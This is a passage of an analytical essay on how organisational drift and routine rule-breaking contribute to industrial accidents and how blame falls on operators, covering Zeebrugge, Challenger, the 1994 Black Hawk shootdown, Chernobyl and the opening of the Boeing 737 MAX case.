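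Correlation can also help. A technician who knows that the alarm is broken may watch the level more closely. This depends on the technician being told, and in a large organisation the person who hears about the alarm may work in a different department.

Cost pressure can weaken several defences over the same period, even if their failures on any given day are independent. Rasmussen therefore rejected the idea that major accidents are coincidences. He cited court reports on Chernobyl, the Zeebrugge ferry, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, and argued that all four disasters followed a "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under competitive pressure.

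### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 water flooded the car deck of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* through its open bow doors, and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's accident record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the death toll at 193, five more than the formal investigation had confirmed that September.

The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have made sure they were shut had gone to the bridge for departure. The captain couldn't see the doors from there and had no indicator light for them. He followed the usual practice and assumed the ship was ready because nobody had told him otherwise. An investigator who worked backwards from the flooding would reach the assistant bosun in very few steps.

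Rasmussen drew a causal tree with many more branches. Some concern the ship's stability. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely sent overloaded lorries, and the people managing passengers let too many aboard. Other branches concern the route. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais. Zeebrugge had a single ramp, which couldn't reach the upper vehicle deck at very high tides, so the crew let water into ballast tanks to lower the bow. They hadn't pumped all of it out when the ship sailed. The remaining branches show how the company's standing orders, the captain's planning and the pressure to leave on time affected the crew's working patterns. These included what Rasmussen called "unsafe heuristics", rules of thumb such as taking silence to mean that the doors were shut.

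The people on these branches worked in different departments and made their decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time on one part of the job. Someone planning the timetable had no particular reason to think about ballast, and someone designing a berth had no reason to think about how a ferry company organised its crews. An analyst can put all the branches on one page after the accident, but nobody in the company had seen them together beforehand.

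Ships from the same company had already gone to sea with their doors open. In 1983, an assistant bosun on a sister ship also fell asleep and left the doors open, but that ship came to no harm. The same omission was much more dangerous on the *Herald* because ballast had lowered its bow. Captains had asked for indicator lights on the bridge, which would have made the limit visible, as Rasmussen recommended, but managers rejected the request.

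Rasmussen went further and argued that if an extra safety measure had removed the "root cause" of such an accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it later. The 1983 incident supports him insofar as replacing one assistant bosun would not have solved the problem. But some defences can prevent a whole type of accident even when the pressure continues. A light on the bridge would have warned captains about open doors no matter who had fallen asleep or how hard managers pressed them to hurry.

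At least one branch of Rasmussen's tree, the company's habit of overfilling ferries, can't have done much to destabilise the ship that evening, because it was carrying about 460 passengers, far fewer than its limit. The tree is therefore more useful for showing how a ferry could capsize than for explaining why this one did.

### Simulating the drift

A diagram can't show that these pressures must produce a steady drift, because they might balance out, or people might notice the danger and turn back. Morrison and Wears explored this with a computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017). They used system dynamics, which represents an organisation as a set of quantities whose rates of change depend on one another, so that a change can feed back on its own cause. In their model, pressure to improve performance makes the boundary of acceptable performance drift,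 and the organisation can end up operating at very high risk of a catastrophe. In a variety of scenarios, the simulation reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen had described, and Morrison and Wears also used it to look for ways of making such a system safer.

A much simpler model, devised here as an illustration, makes the feedback easier to follow. Let *m* be the distance between everyday work and the true limit, measured in standard deviations of the random monthly variation. People reduce this margin by 2 per cent after every month without an accident, so next month's margin is 0.98 × *m*. An accident happens when a month's variation exceeds the margin. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the margin starts at 10, the results are as follows.

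| Years without an accident | Margin (*m*) | Chance of an accident in the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1 in 680 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1 in 30 |

The accident-free record gets longer as the danger grows, so managers who rely on that record will feel most confident in the seventh year, when the danger is greatest. About three in four organisations that fit these equations would still get through all seven years without an accident.

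Simulations like these show that Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce drift, but because the modeller builds those assumptions in, the results can't establish that real companies behave this way. To find out whether they do, researchers need records that people made while the work was still changing.

### *Challenger* and the rules that moved

NASA's space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had failed and let hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at the contractor that made the boosters had objected to the launch because they worried about how cold weather would affect the seals. A presidential commission found that managers had gone ahead anyway, and it portrayed NASA as breaking its own rules to keep to its schedule.

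The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first accepted this account and planned to use the launch as a case of organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the archives changed her mind. In the thirteenth month of the project, she examined three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that the people involved had followed NASA's rules. For example, managers had imposed a "launch constraint" after serious O-ring damage in 1985 and then waived it before every later flight. The commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out an extra review and approved an exception.

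Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found a repeating sequence. Engineers discovered O-ring damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next flights returned safely, so the decision became a precedent, and when worse damage appeared, the engineers judged it against the new standard. She called this the normalization of deviance. Managers and engineers agreed at each step, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves prepared the earlier risk assessments.

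Her explanation for why this went on so long partly resembles Rasmussen's. Both managers and engineers regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of engineering. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on problems with the parachutes, because if they failed NASA would lose expensive boosters in the sea. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said.

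But Vaughan put more weight on how information travelled. Several flights often passed without damage before it occurred again, so the warning signs were mixed, and once damage became frequent, people came to see it as routine. In the reviews before each launch, engineers at the lowest level argued for a day over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the matter took up two pages and ten minutes. Safety staff outside the programme mostly heard about problems that the engineers had already classed as serious.

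At Zeebrugge, the ferry's crew failed to do something that everyone agreed they should do, whereas at NASA the standard itself shifted to fit what had already happened. People often blur this distinction. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for instance, explains normalization of deviance as the way departures from safety protocols become ingrained. But Vaughan found that NASA was following its procedures, so an auditor who checked would have found no violations.

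### The Black Hawks and practical drift

In a third kind of drift, the written rules stay the same while different groups separately depart from them. Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, called this practical drift in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000) and defined it as the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure.

His case was the shooting down of two American Black Hawk helicopters by two American F-15 fighters in a no-fly zone over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, which killed all 26 people on board the helicopters. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report to Congress by the government's audit office, later reviewed the Air Force's investigation. The fighter pilots had looked at the helicopters and mistaken them for Iraqi ones, which would be enough to blame the accident on operator error.

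The F-15 pilots did not expect to meet friendly aircraft. Their task was to check that the zone was clear before others flew in. But the helicopter crews had got used to entering the zone before this check, and they were on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The day's tasking order had no details of the helicopter flight, so the controller in the radar plane gave the F-15 pilots none, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*.

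Each group's habits suited its own work, but the combination was dangerous because each group relied on the others to follow the written plan. Snook concluded that the people involved had behaved much as theories of organisations would predict. This is close to Rasmussen's point about defence in depth, but it doesn't depend on anyone trying to cut costs. Two groups' practices can diverge while each group does its own task well. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, traced the same shootdown to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation, which also places the problem in the connections between people.

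### Organisations that drift without an accident

All these examples come from disasters, so they don't show how often organizations cut corners without one. Vaughan studied NASA because *Challenger* had exploded, Snook studied the no-fly zone because 26 people had died there, and Rasmussen's four court reports all concern disasters. Researchers rarely study a ferry company that has cut corners for thirty years without losing a ship.

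Drift might be just as common in companies that have no serious accidents. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 900 have drifted from their original safety standards and 100 have not. Nine of the 900 have a serious accident, and so does one of the 100. A researcher who investigates all ten accidents will find drift behind nine of them and may well conclude that it is the main cause. But the risk was 1 per cent in both groups, so drift made no difference in this example. The researcher would have had to look at the 990 companies without a serious accident to discover that.

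Vaughan criticised the commission for choosing its evidence in hindsight. Its members were shocked to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on the engineering charts for the boosters, but those were the only charts they had asked for. She found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA put over 700 parts in the same category of risk as the boosters, and nearly all of them flew for years without destroying a shuttle. A sceptic could make a similar complaint about studies of drift in general, that they too choose their evidence in hindsight.

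She also suggested that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change", and her examples included the decline of Victorian attitudes to sex. If she is right, finding such acceptance in the history of an accident is not very informative. Some drift is probably beneficial, because people often discover that a precaution was pointless or that a different way of working is quicker and safer. Rasmussen himself thought it might be safer to work close to a known limit than to demand a wide margin that would shrink unpredictably.

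The theory can become circular, too. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the true limit lies. An accident can be explained by saying that the organisation had drifted to the limit, and the absence of one by saying that it had not drifted far enough, so neither outcome tests the theory. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) reports that Rasmussen "observed a natural tendency" to drift, but his 1997 paper gives no measurements of how far or how fast any organisation had moved.

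Some of the evidence survives these objections. The documents Vaughan used date from before the accident, so neither she nor the commission read the growing tolerance of O-ring damage into the past. At the end of her 1996 book, she also warned that NASA was again cutting budgets and putting production first, and that history was repeating itself. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, and Vaughan attributed the disaster to the same causes. Her warning counts only slightly in her favour, because she had given no date, the shuttle was dangerous in any case, and it completed 87 flights between the two disasters.

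The arithmetic of the four defences doesn't depend on choosing cases after the event. If several defences decay at once, the risk rises steeply, even while no accidents happen. It is still uncertain how often and how quickly defences decay in practice. Researchers could measure this by choosing companies without regard to their accident records, testing each defence separately and repeating the tests every year. When Cook and Rasmussen looked for work that tracked how close organisations were to their limits, they found few results.

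Critics of operator-error verdicts can make part of their case without settling whether drift makes accidents more likely. The earlier sailings with open doors, like the near miss at Davis-Besse, suggest that the operators were not unusually careless. But critics would need the missing comparison to show that cost pressure caused a particular disaster, or that a company without such pressure would have avoided it.

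The people involved may not welcome the explanation either. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Roger Boisjoly objected. He was the contractor's engineer who had argued hardest against launching *Challenger*, and he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Fifteen working engineers, all from the same profession and programme, took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, and seven of them opposed launching.

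## Why operators break rules

After an accident, operators who broke rules have an obvious reason to blame the pressure of work, and their employers have one to blame the operators. Some researchers have reduced this problem by asking operators about rule-breaking in everyday work, when there was no disaster to explain. The operators described pressures like those in Rasmussen's account of cost and effort, but some also admitted breaking rules because following them was a nuisance.

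Researchers interpret rule-breaking differently, partly because they disagree about what rules are for. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) identifies two opposed views in the research since 1986. In one, rules set fixed limits on what operators may do, and managers should suppress violations. In the other, operators are the experts and work out rules to suit local conditions.

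### Four kinds of violation

Psychologists often divide violations into routine, situational, optimising and exceptional ones. Reason (2008) gives examples of each in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*.

Routine violations are habitual shortcuts. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks that people wear across a park when the official paths take longer. In *Inevitable violations?*, Catino (2026) describes one such shortcut among Italian railway maintenance crews, who often started work on the track before the traffic controller had closed the line. One person told him, "It's always been done this way, even if it's wrong."

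Optimising violations serve a personal aim, such as excitement or relief from boredom. Some mariners have steered close to an approaching ship to show off their skill, and Reason says this contributed to several collisions.

Exceptional violations are rare responses to unusual circumstances. In an accident that has happened several times, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into a pit and collapses from hydrogen sulphide fumes. The other has learned to stay out and radio for help, but jumps in to save the first and collapses too.

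Situational violations happen because the workplace makes a rule difficult or impossible to follow. The standard example is British shunters, who joined railway wagons by hand. British Rail's rule book forbade them to stand between wagons while any were moving. But some couplings were too short to connect except in the moment when the wagons met and compressed their buffers. A shunter who had to join these wagons straight away had to wait between them as they came together. British shunters were still dying between wagons every year a century after Congress had tried to get American brakemen out from between railway cars.

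British Rail commissioned research on rule violations after investigators had implicated them in accidents, and *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents* (Free, 1994) reported the results. The psychologist Rebecca Lawton surveyed shunters and concluded in a 1998 article that when rules don't work in a particular situation, "people will violate in order to do the job". Catino quotes this and also cites Lawton's point that supervisors who are close to a work group may come to share its norms and support its violations.

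The shunters' case also shows why it is hard to count violations by category. Someone who first breaks a rule out of necessity may find the new way easier and keep using it when there is no need, so a situational violation becomes a routine one.

### A Dutch coke factory

In *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, Mascini (2005) judged violations by people's reasons for them, to avoid outcome bias. He studied a coke factory where about 270 permanent staff worked with flammable gases and heavy machinery. In 1995 he spent a month accompanying shifts. In 1998 he collected 104 questionnaires and interviewed 69 people, with a response rate of 72 per cent. The managers had volunteered the factory because its accident rate was still above average after heavy spending on safety, so it may not be typical.

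Staff followed most of the rules, but they also broke some regularly, and Mascini found three kinds of reason.

Operators sometimes broke rules because following them was too much trouble. A repairman had finished work on one oven and moved on to another when he realised that he still had two bolts to grind. The rules required fire hoses and extinguishers for grinding, and bringing them back would have taken about half an hour. He didn't want to work overtime, so he ground the bolts without them after asking a colleague to keep watch.

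Sometimes people wanted to comply but faced pressure not to, usually because production was in trouble. Mascini called these cases dilemmas.

Sometimes they considered the rule "impossible", meaning too general, far-fetched or counterproductive. Another repairman explained that he could spend half an hour collecting forms, extinguishers and other gear for a weld that took two or three minutes. He preferred to use a fire hose that was already there, and thought this was just as safe. Mascini came across this kind of violation most often, though he gives no figures. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the four standard kinds, because people can break a rule they think is foolish out of habit or as a one-off improvisation.

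### The North Sea survey

Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (1998), in *Bending The Rules*, tried to measure how much different reasons matter. They report a study of 182 operators and supervisors working offshore in the North Sea for Shell companies. Four things predicted how much someone broke rules:

- expecting to have to bend rules to get the work done
- a feeling of "powerfulness", or being skilled enough to do the job without following every procedure
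- seeing opportunities for shortcuts or better methods
- poor planning, which left people solving problems as they arose

These four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in people's rule-breaking. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them. It accounted for only 20 per cent, and adding it to the four factors raised the total to 67 per cent. The researchers concluded that managers should concentrate on measures such as planning and better procedures rather than on punishment.

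The 64 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who breaks rules every week will expect to break them next week, so the expectation may partly result from the behaviour it predicts. The result for punishment is hard to apply elsewhere. Hudson and colleagues say that Shell had largely solved the problems of supervision and deterrence at these sites. If supervision was strict everywhere, it would have varied too little to predict who broke rules, even if it was preventing many violations. The study therefore suggests that more supervision would have achieved little on those platforms, but not that a badly supervised workplace could do without it. One of the paper's five authors worked for Shell, though it isn't obvious that the company would have preferred this conclusion, which puts much of the responsibility on its own planning.

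In a separate offshore study, the researchers divided workers into "wolves", who were comfortable with breaking rules, and "sheep", who were not.

| | Reported breaking rules recently | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 29.6% | 33.8% |
| Sheep | 14.1% | 22.5% |

The largest group had not broken rules recently but would have had little trouble doing so. The paper gives no sample size for this study, but all four percentages would fit a group of just 71 people, with ten in the smallest category. The industry adopted the idea anyway. The Energy Institute's *Managing Rule Breaking* (2013), a tool for managers, sorts most people into sheep and wolves.

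Hudson and colleagues say that the real causes of rule-breaking lie mostly outside the individual. Their results only partly support this. Poor planning is outside the operator's control, but feeling powerful is a characteristic of the individual, and the ability to spot shortcuts is too, to some extent. Hudson and colleagues add that managers and supervisors probably feel the most powerful.

### The double bind

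Operators can reasonably expect to break a rule if their supervisors want the job finished regardless. This puts them in a double bind, a term Reason applies to the crews at Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. The formal rule requires them to stop, their supervisors signal that the work should go on, and nobody enforces the rule until after an accident.

Mascini heard several accounts of this at the coke factory. Welding near the gas-cleaning plant normally required a permit, fire extinguishers and a test for carbon monoxide. A mechanical inspector recalled that during one urgent fault, staff did only the test, which let them start within ten minutes. When he pointed out the inconsistency, his supervisors joked about it.

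Supervisors rarely accepted a refusal. One told an operator to go down into a large tank in a container meant for scaffold poles, because the crane had no proper cage for carrying people. The operator refused, so the supervisor went down himself and afterwards kept pointing out that he had got the job done. Another operator was fighting a coke fire from behind a fence when a manager took the hose from him and climbed onto the fence to reach a metre further. When the operator made a sarcastic remark about how safe that was, the manager told him to act as if he had seen nothing or put the fire out himself.

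An operator who refuses therefore risks ridicule or reprisals, while one who agrees will probably get the blame if something goes wrong.

Something similar seems to have happened in Italy shortly before midnight on 30 August 2023, when a train travelling at about 100 km/h killed five track workers at Brandizzo station, near Turin. Catino reports, from the initial investigations, that the network company's head of operations at the site had let them start work even though the traffic controller had refused permission in three phone calls between 23:26 and 23:47. The plan was apparently to watch for trains and warn the men to step aside. A train had just gone by, and the head of operations may have mistaken it for the last one. Finishing late would have delayed trains and cost the company money in penalties.

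The head of operations could have waited, or called off the work, and accepted the consequences, so Catino goes too far in calling violations like this "inevitable". Catino has better evidence that the practice was common and that supervisors tolerated it. In the days after the accident, the authorities or the unions received hundreds of reports from workers who said their employers had sent them onto the track without authorisation. By then the workers had a reason to say so, and Catino's interviewees included defence lawyers. But one victim's phone recorded the instruction "If I say train, go that way" moments before the accident, when nobody yet had a reason to make excuses.

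### Working to rule

Railway unions have long used the gap between rules and practice to put pressure on managers. In a work-to-rule, employees turn up as usual but follow every regulation exactly. *Do as I say, not as I do*, from the Railway Work, Life & Death research project on historical railway accidents, explains that staff needed shortcuts to keep to time. Managers feared strict obedience because it could bring the system to a halt.

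In 1965, the 1,000 members of a railway union branch in Canterbury, New Zealand, decided to work strictly to the rules. Papers Past's *A.S.R.S. Men Decide To Work To Rules*, a newspaper report from the time, warned that this could slow trains throughout the South Island. The members were protesting the government's refusal to amend a regulation so that staff who had broken the regulations could be rehabilitated.

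Work-to-rule actions show that normal output depends on staff not insisting on every rule. If staff could keep to the timetable while obeying all the rules, obeying them would be no threat. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on anyone's explanation of their own behaviour. But it can't show how much of normal output depends on dangerous violations, because a work-to-rule also withdraws goodwill. Reason describes how British train crews insisted on all the breaks and rest periods they were due but did not usually claim, which left trains scattered around the country at the end of the day. A driver who gives up a break isn't necessarily breaking a safety rule. Employees in a dispute may also choose the slowest reading of an ambiguous rule.

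### Free choice and bad rules

Some violations have little to do with an employer's demands. According to Reason, the people most likely to bend rules are young men with a high opinion of their own skill, who care less than others about disapproval or bad outcomes. In a survey of 1,656 drivers that Hudson and colleagues cite, those who reported more deliberate violations were more likely to have accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and time on the road. Reported slips of attention and misjudgements did not predict accidents. Many of these drivers were presumably hurrying for personal reasons.

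Some rules deserve to be broken. Reason explains that companies tend to add a prohibition after each accident, while the work stays much the same. Eventually the permitted actions may not be enough to finish the job. In a survey of about 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in England, only 58 per cent said they had the procedures open in front of them while working. More than half of the operators, and 51 per cent of the managers, used informal notes instead, which workers called "black books" and passed on to newcomers.

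Following a bad rule can be fatal. When the *Piper Alpha* oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, the emergency instructions told people to gather in the accommodation area, which was in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died. Some divers ignored the instructions, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. But a rule can also be right when it seems wrong, such as the instruction to stay out of a gas-filled pit. Hudson and colleagues also warn that people who break a rule nearly always assume that everyone else is following the rules, as each group did before the Black Hawk shootdown.

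Mascini's interviews cover all these possibilities, but they don't separate free choice from constraint very well. He argues that people are to blame when they knowingly take a risk they didn't have to take. He therefore blames the repairman who ground the bolts, but not automatically the one who wanted to weld with only a fire hose nearby. Yet both left out required fire equipment to save about half an hour on a very short job. The second man believed the hose made him safe, but an interview can't establish whether he was right. Both were also under time pressure, since the first faced overtime and the second said he had to finish within a set time.

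People may also choose the explanation that suits them. The first repairman's story is fairly believable because it doesn't flatter him, but calling a rule foolish makes the speaker look sensible, and this was the reason Mascini heard most often. In *Rationalizing Violation*, Busby and Iszatt-White study the accounts people give of their intentions when they break safety rules. Watching people work helps a little. Mascini did some observation, and Iszatt-White (2007) based a study of road maintenance on it in *Catching them at it*. But an observer can see a worker leave an extinguisher behind without knowing why.

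To check the workers' judgement, Mascini asked supervisors what they thought. The supervisors usually objected to breaking "impossible" rules, but some of them broke the same rules themselves. One always told his staff to shut off a gas supply before a certain job but didn't always do so himself, because he was sure he would know what to do if the gas came on. Mascini accepts that the rule may have been unnecessary or that the supervisor may have been overconfident.

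His evidence that workers were constrained is strongest for the dilemmas, where they described specific orders and what happened when they refused, though he mostly has only the workers' accounts. An earlier Dutch version, *Regelovertredingen, menselijke fouten en industriële rampen* (2001), calls the study purely exploratory. Without counts, the study can't show what share of violations the workers freely chose.

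An experiment could help show why operators break rules. If managers put extinguishers beside every oven and allowed enough time for each job, violations caused by inconvenience or time pressure should become rarer. Workers who kept grinding bolts without an extinguisher would have much less of an excuse.

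## What the verdict leaves out and whom it protects

An investigator needs the rule book to find out whether an operator broke a rule, and usually needs the designers' calculations to find out whether it mattered. The organisation that holds these documents may be the one that will take the blame if the operator doesn't. This was the case after the Chernobyl disaster and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and when the British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches. Each time, the early account focused on the operators and changed when outsiders learned undisclosed facts about the technology.

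### The first verdict on Chernobyl

On the night of 25 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were preparing to test whether a turbine at the fourth reactor could, while running down, drive the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over. The plan called for a thermal power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts. At 00:28 the power fell almost to zero. The operators pulled most of the control rods out of the core but could raise the power only to 200 megawatts. They began the test anyway, at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later, the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the reactor exploded.

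Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, reported to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, on 3 July. According to the working notes in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), he said that the staff had broken rules and that the reactor had serious flaws, but that the staff's mistakes were the key cause. The official news agency then announced that the Politburo had traced the accident to "a series of gross breaches" of the operating rules by plant workers, as NZPA-Reuter's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* reported.

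In late August a delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented the Soviet account to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Its working document, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), drew on the conclusions of Shcherbina's commission. The delegation conceded some design flaws but put heavy blame on the reactor staff. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called the report very frank. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) spent the following week writing its own summary, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. INSAG-1 attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", which features of the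 reactor had made worse.

The advisers explained that this type of reactor, the RBMK, became unstable at low power, and they criticised its heavy reliance on operators. But they had no evidence to check the operating rules against, and they took at least one rule from conversations with Soviet experts. They found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to work out alternatives.

### Which violations stood

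In 1991 a commission set up by the Soviet nuclear regulator and chaired by N. A. Shteynberg compared the allegations with the plant's written procedures. INSAG printed the commission's findings as an annex to its revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, IAEA, 1992).

| What INSAG-1 alleged | What INSAG-7 found | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | Not a violation, because no such rule existed | Low power made the reactor less stable |
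| An operator mishandled the controls, and power collapsed | Not established; the cause is unknown | Led operators to withdraw more rods |
| They left too few control rods in the core | Violation | Probably decisive, together with the design of the rods |
| They ran extra pumps and exceeded the approved flow | Running all eight was allowed, but the flow through some exceeded the limit | Disputed |
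| They switched off important safety systems, including emergency core cooling | The chief engineer could authorise switching off the cooling for the test, but it stayed off for about 11 hours | None |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines | Not a violation; the rules required this at low power | Probably none |
| They disabled protection against low water level and low pressure in the steam drums | The pressure setting was allowed; the water-level setting was wrong, but a second level of protection still worked | None |

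The two parts of INSAG-7 differ on whether switching off the emergency cooling broke the rules. The Shteynberg commission lists it as a violation, while INSAG says the procedures did not prohibit it in principle. Both agree that the chief engineer had the power to approve it, but INSAG adds that the approval could hardly cover 11 hours of running at half power with the system off, which was not part of the test. The fairest conclusion is that the operators were allowed to disconnect the system but not to leave it off for so long.

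The clearest false accusation is that the operators broke a rule against running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts. Officials introduced that rule after the accident. In July, Shcherbina told the Politburo that there was "now" a regulation requiring an immediate shutdown at that level. Two months later, INSAG's members wrote that normal safety procedures forbade continuous operation below it.

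Explanations of the collapse in power changed similarly. In July Shcherbina blamed a failure of the automatic regulators, but INSAG-1 blames an operator for mishandling the controls. INSAG-7 is closer to Shcherbina's account and finds "no operator error as such", although one passage by the Shteynberg commission criticises the engineer for correcting an imbalance too slowly. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* still calls the loss of power a serious operator slip and treats disabling the turbine protection as a violation. INSAG-7 supports neither description, so his account of a crew in a double bind needs some correction.

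The violation that mattered concerned the reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorber left in the core. The rules required operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15. A calculation after the accident put it at 8 just before the test. The staff had also run the reactor at or below the limit for more than six hours the previous day, and the Shteynberg commission assumed they did so deliberately.

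INSAG's members wrote in 1986 that the plant computer gave the operator a clear warning about the rods just before the test, but it had only recorded the data, and analysts calculated the margin later at another power station. The plant's own equipment for calculating it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure even in normal use. The operators probably knew that the margin was shrinking, but not how small it had become. They thought they needed it mainly to keep the power evenly spread through the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

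### How the shutdown system could add power

The upper part of an RBMK control rod absorbed neutrons and so slowed the chain reaction. A length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, hung below the absorber. It was there to keep water out of the channel when operators raised the absorber. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end.

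When the engineer pressed the button, the rods began to descend at about 0.4 metres a second. For roughly the first three seconds, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of each channel, which sped up the reaction there. The absorbers were entering the top of the core, but the upper and lower halves of this very large core were behaving almost like separate reactors, so slowing the reaction at the top did little to control it at the bottom.

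The effect depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Later calculations suggested that with a margin of 30 rods, the descending rods would have slowed the reaction strongly, but that with a margin of 7 they would have sped it up for the first eight seconds of the 18-second insertion.

The extra heat then boiled more of the cooling water. In many reactors steam slows the reaction, but in this reactor's condition that night, steam sped it up. More heat produced more steam, which produced more heat. Some calculations show the total power rising by a factor of several tens in about five seconds.

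The Shteynberg commission found no sign of a runaway reaction before the engineer pressed the button, and it could not establish why he pressed it. The institute that designed the reactor calculated in 1990 that the rods alone would not have done enough damage, and suggested additional causes such as trouble with the pumps. INSAG thought the rods were probably decisive but did not claim to be certain what started the surge.

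A crew that obeyed the rules could have met the same danger. The commission described a reactor running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when an automatic system cuts its power to 200 or 300 megawatts. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, would build up in the core, and operators would have to withdraw rods to compensate. After about an hour, the margin could fall below 15. The rules would then require a shutdown, which could itself cause an explosion.

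### Who knew about the rods

Engineers had discovered the effect in late 1983, while starting up Chernobyl's fourth reactor and another at Ignalina in Lithuania. That December the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the design, warned that more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". In February 1984 the chief designer told the plants that it intended to limit the number of rods operators could withdraw completely. Nobody put the limit into the operating procedures. INSAG later found that people had apparently widely believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

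An earlier warning also seems not to have reached Chernobyl. The official explanation for a 1975 accident at the Leningrad power station was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But the following year a government commission recommended work on the shutdown system, which suggests that its members suspected the design. Viktor Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director since 1970, told the Politburo that he and his colleagues had not known that something similar had happened at Leningrad.

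In July 1986 Shcherbina told the Politburo that the rods could at first speed up the reaction as they entered the core. Legasov was at that meeting, yet the account his delegation gave in Vienna less than eight weeks later left this out. Western analysts helped expose the omission. Some had trouble reproducing the published power surge from steam alone, so they looked for another mechanism and identified the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

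Soviet officials had reason to protect the RBMK. The country had brought 15 of the reactors into operation, and a group of experts had warned Shcherbina's commission that an international inspection would leave the RBMK "ostracized". At the Politburo meeting A. G. Meshkov, a deputy minister in the ministry responsible for the design, insisted that the reactor was safe if the staff followed the rules. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, accused him of trying to shift all the blame onto the people who ran the station. According to another set of notes in the National Security Archive, a representative of the safety regulator admitted that its staff had never gone back to analyse the design's deficiencies. According to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the revision, Soviet representatives scapegoated the operators to save face and avoid possible sanctions on their industry.

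By the time of that meeting, the shift supervisor, Akimov, and the engineer at the controls, Toptunov, were dead. A court later sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the test, to ten years in prison, of which he served three. He continued to dispute the official account, and in 1995 he argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even INSAG-7 was wrong about the cooling water, though he accepted that the flow through two or three of the pumps had been too high.

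In material from a 2006 conference, the European Nuclear Society still repeated the first verdict on Chernobyl, that the crew caused the accident by switching off safety systems, although INSAG-7 had found that these actions made little or no difference. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, updated in April 2026, instead attributes the accident to a flawed design and inadequately trained staff.

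### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down, and it could do this repeatedly. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, and 157 people died.

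Boeing's early statements drew attention to the pilots. In November 2018 the company pointed out that a different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash and had stopped the problem by switching off the electric trim. It added that the preliminary accident report did not establish whether the crew that crashed had tried this. After the Ethiopian crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, suggested that pilots had not completely followed the procedures.

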